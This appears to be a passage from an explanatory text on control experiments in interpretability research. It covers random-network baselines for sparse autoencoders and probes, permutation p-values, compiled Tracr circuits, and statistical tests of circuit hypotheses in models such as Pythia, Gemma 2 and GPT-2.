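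Researchers still use control tasks, but they have to design each one around the shortcut that worries them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, so that position can't help a probe tell those activations apart. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5, probes trained on the real labels beat these controls by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

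### Features in random transformers

We can also randomise the network instead of the labels. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) to check sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few features. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. They trained autoencoders on the original and random models and compared the results.

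One of their main measures was an automatic interpretability score. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a short description of the feature. It then reads passages with certain tokens marked and uses the description to judge whether the feature is active on those tokens. A high score means the description predicts where the feature is active.

In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and the autoencoders reconstructed both versions' activations about equally well by several measures. Yet the interpretability score fell almost to chance when the researchers gave the trained model fresh random numbers for every token it read. The score can therefore detect pure noise, but it often couldn't show whether the model had been trained.

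A random transformer still receives real text, which probably explains much of this. Each token enters the network as its own list of numbers, and random weights don't erase the differences between the lists. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that is active only on the word "serendipitous". Such a feature is easy to describe accurately, so it scores high even though the network has learned nothing.

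Heap and colleagues separated the models better by measuring how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. They used entropy, which is

−Σ p log2 p,

where p is the share of the feature's activity that falls on each token. A feature that is active on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as we would expect if those layers held more abstract features. In the random models it tended to stay low.

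However, a feature's high entropy, or spread over many tokens, doesn't by itself suggest an abstract concept, because entropy was also high in the model that received fresh noise for every token. The feature also has to score well on interpretability. Heap and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, and they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

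The overlap isn't universal either. The random versions of the smallest Pythia models had relatively low interpretability scores. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones, and in which autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

### Features that hardly move from random

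Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and restricted the autoencoder instead. Each feature in an autoencoder has a direction in activation space, which normally starts at random and changes during training. In one of their baselines, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

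Their main tests used Google's Gemma 2 2B. The table compares the headline scores of ordinary autoencoders and the restricted baselines.

| Score | Ordinary | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

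In the editing test, the researchers might replace some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model's output should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

The restricted autoencoder may have learned a good deal about the model's features, so these similar scores may be less damning than they look. A direction that must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point can still turn by up to 37 degrees. It can then have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was at right angles to its starting point, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

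Another baseline, with fixed directions, usually did worse. It explained 0.58 of the variation in one comparison, against 0.85 for the ordinary autoencoder, and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, against 0.72 to 0.74. But it matched the ordinary version at detecting concepts in at least one setting. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will line up with a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores may be necessary for a meaningful set of features but are not sufficient.

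### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to track the people's emotions. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If we test 1,000 places that contain only noise, and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false positive, we should expect about 50 false positives.

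*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), also by Méloux and colleagues, deliberately repeats this kind of mistake. They fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT model with random weights. Several components of its activations appeared to correlate with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this with some success.

Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations. The probe should still succeed, because even a random BERT's activations carry information about which words are in the input, and a word like "terrible" helps predict sentiment. The experiment shows only that a probe can predict sentiment from the activations, not that the network computes sentiment.

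Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should state which questions about the network the explanation is meant to answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure error. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = the average, over the questions q, of D(the network's answer to q, the answer that e predicts),

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. The choice of questions matters a great deal. As explanations of the thirteen-unit network, circuits M and M* both have zero error on ordinary runs, but only M does on interchange interventions. For those questions, the error is simply 1 minus the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

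They also recommend running the whole analysis again on a set of random networks. If B is the number of random networks, then

p = (1 + the number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1).

If none of 20 random networks does as well as the real one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. If one does, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095. When researchers applied this test to probes, some apparent discoveries disappeared and others became much less impressive.

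A low p doesn't show which explanation is right, though. In the small XOR network described earlier, two algorithms both had perfect IIA, and both might easily beat every random network. Méloux and colleagues regard this as the deeper problem. They recommend reporting all the explanations that fit, then trying to narrow them down by running more varied interventions or restricting the kinds of explanation allowed. Running fewer kinds of intervention can't help, because an explanation that correctly predicts the results of all the interventions also does so for any subset of them.

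### What random transformers can already do

These comparisons assume that a random network lacks the relevant structure, but *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that. Zhong and Andreas froze the random weights in the middle of small transformers. They trained only the embeddings, which turn tokens and their positions into lists of numbers, and the final matrix, which turns activations into scores for each possible output. The table shows the percentage of test problems answered correctly. "Width" is the number of values in each list.

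| Task | Random middle, width 1,024 | Random middle, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100.0 | 1.3 | 97.2 |
| Finding the item that follows a marker | 100.0 | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 100.0 | 26.6 | 67.5 |
| Checking that parentheses balance | 100.0 | 87.3 | 100.0 |

The trained embeddings can't solve the task alone. In modular addition, each number's embedding is the same whatever the other number is, so the frozen layers have to combine the two. The networks also solved sums that weren't in their training data. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the final matrix, the network got 0.4 percent of new sums right, so the inputs have to reach the random layers in a suitable form.

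The wide networks even resembled ordinary trained networks internally. In modular addition, the embeddings formed circles, and two measures suggested that the network used something like the clock algorithm. In the marker task, the attention heads behaved much like induction heads.

Zhong and Andreas explain this as a kind of selection. A wide random network carries out many computations along different directions in its activation space, and some of them are useful. Training the embeddings steers the inputs into a small subspace where the random weights already do roughly what the task needs. This doesn't work nearly as well when the task has no underlying rule. On a task of memorising 262,144 arbitrary pairings, a random transformer of width 128 got 4.5 percent right, while a fully trained one got 80.5 percent.

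A random transformer with trained embeddings therefore can't serve as a negative control for addition, because a test that finds the clock there may well be correct. A completely untrained transformer can't add, but it may contain parts that could add if they received the numbers in the right form. A flexible alignment map might put the numbers in that form, much as trained embeddings do. This could help explain why Geiger, Wu and colleagues, using rotations, found useful structure in random networks only when the hidden layer was far wider than the input.

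A random network is a good comparison for testing whether training gave a model some feature, because it shows what was there before training. It is less useful for testing whether a model contains a mechanism at all, since random weights may already contain a rough version of it. For that, we need a system known to lack the mechanism, such as M*, or an algorithm known to be wrong, such as Sutter and colleagues' carry that changes a sum by 7.

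Méloux and colleagues suggest several other comparisons, including randomising only one block of a network or using a copy saved partway through training. If a feature remains after we randomise the block that supposedly computes it, the feature must come from somewhere else.

### Circuits that someone built

Tracr provides positive controls for transformers. It takes a program written in RASP, a language designed around the operations transformers perform, and compiles it into a transformer's weights. Since we know the program, we know which components and connections the transformer uses to run it.

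Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, used two Tracr networks to check a set of statistical tests for circuits. One network reverses a sequence, and the other works out what share of its input tokens are the letter x. They then applied the tests to four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers. The three strictest tests are:

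- *Equivalence.* The circuit alone and the full model should each outscore the other on about half the inputs, within ten percentage points.
- *Independence.* With the circuit removed, the rest of the model's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
- *Minimality.* Removing any connection from the circuit should usually matter more than removing a connection that the researchers added at random.

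| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence (Tracr) | pass | pass | pass |
| Share of x's (Tracr) | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction, small transformer | fail | pass | pass |
| Variable names in code comments, small transformer | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object identification, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Choosing a later year, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

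The compiled circuits' success shows that a circuit can pass the tests. But the equivalence test is so strict that a circuit would fail if it scored below the full model on every input by an amount too small to notice. Passing the equivalence or independence test is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a circuit passes when the data don't reveal a problem. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the tests miss a problem.

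The failed circuits aren't arbitrary collections of parts, since both GPT-2 circuits reproduced the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits that contained 90 percent of the model's connections. But they seem to include unnecessary parts. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the later-year circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, with little effect on how well either circuit matched the model.

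In GPT-2, the researchers removed components by replacing their activations with those from a similar input. Removing the whole model this way did less damage than removing only the proposed circuit. This didn't happen when they replaced activations with zeros, so part of a circuit's apparent importance can come from the choice of replacement.

### Do the results carry over to ordinary models?

Compiled networks may be too easy a check because, like the thirteen-unit network, they have a separate place for each variable. A method that only matches variables to separate units would succeed on them but fail on the two-unit network with the 20-degree rotation.

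InterpBench, a collection of transformers that Gupta and colleagues released in 2024, aims to provide more realistic positive controls. Its networks are trained by gradient descent, but the training also rewards them for responding to interchange interventions as a chosen algorithm predicts, and penalises any influence on the output from parts outside the intended circuit. The resulting networks look more like ordinary trained transformers than Tracr's do, so they are useful for grading circuit-finding methods. They are less useful for checking interchange interventions themselves, because they were trained on the same kind of test.

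In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained language models in which most of the weights had to be zero. Each unit had only a few connections, so the researchers could isolate small circuits for simple tasks and understand many of their parts. The restriction made the models less capable for their size, and the researchers had only preliminary evidence that the method could help explain ordinary dense models. These networks are also weaker positive controls than Tracr's, because nobody specified their algorithms in advance and there is no original program to check an interpretation against.

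Researchers can test feature methods on artificial activations made from known features, instead of building a network. Korznikov and colleagues created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added about 20 at a time to make each activation. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on these activations, giving each the correct number of features and the correct average number active at once.

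When every feature was equally common, an autoencoder design called TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 percent of the variation in the activations. TopK's success shows that the features could be recovered.

Features in real models vary widely in how often they are active, so the researchers also ran a version in which the most common features appeared about once in 16 samples and the rarest about once in 300,000. All four designs now explained about 71 percent of the variation. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common ones. Missing a very rare feature adds almost nothing to the total reconstruction error, so an autoencoder can score fairly well without finding it. The planted features were active independently of one another, unlike those in real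 text, so the exact percentages may differ for a language model.
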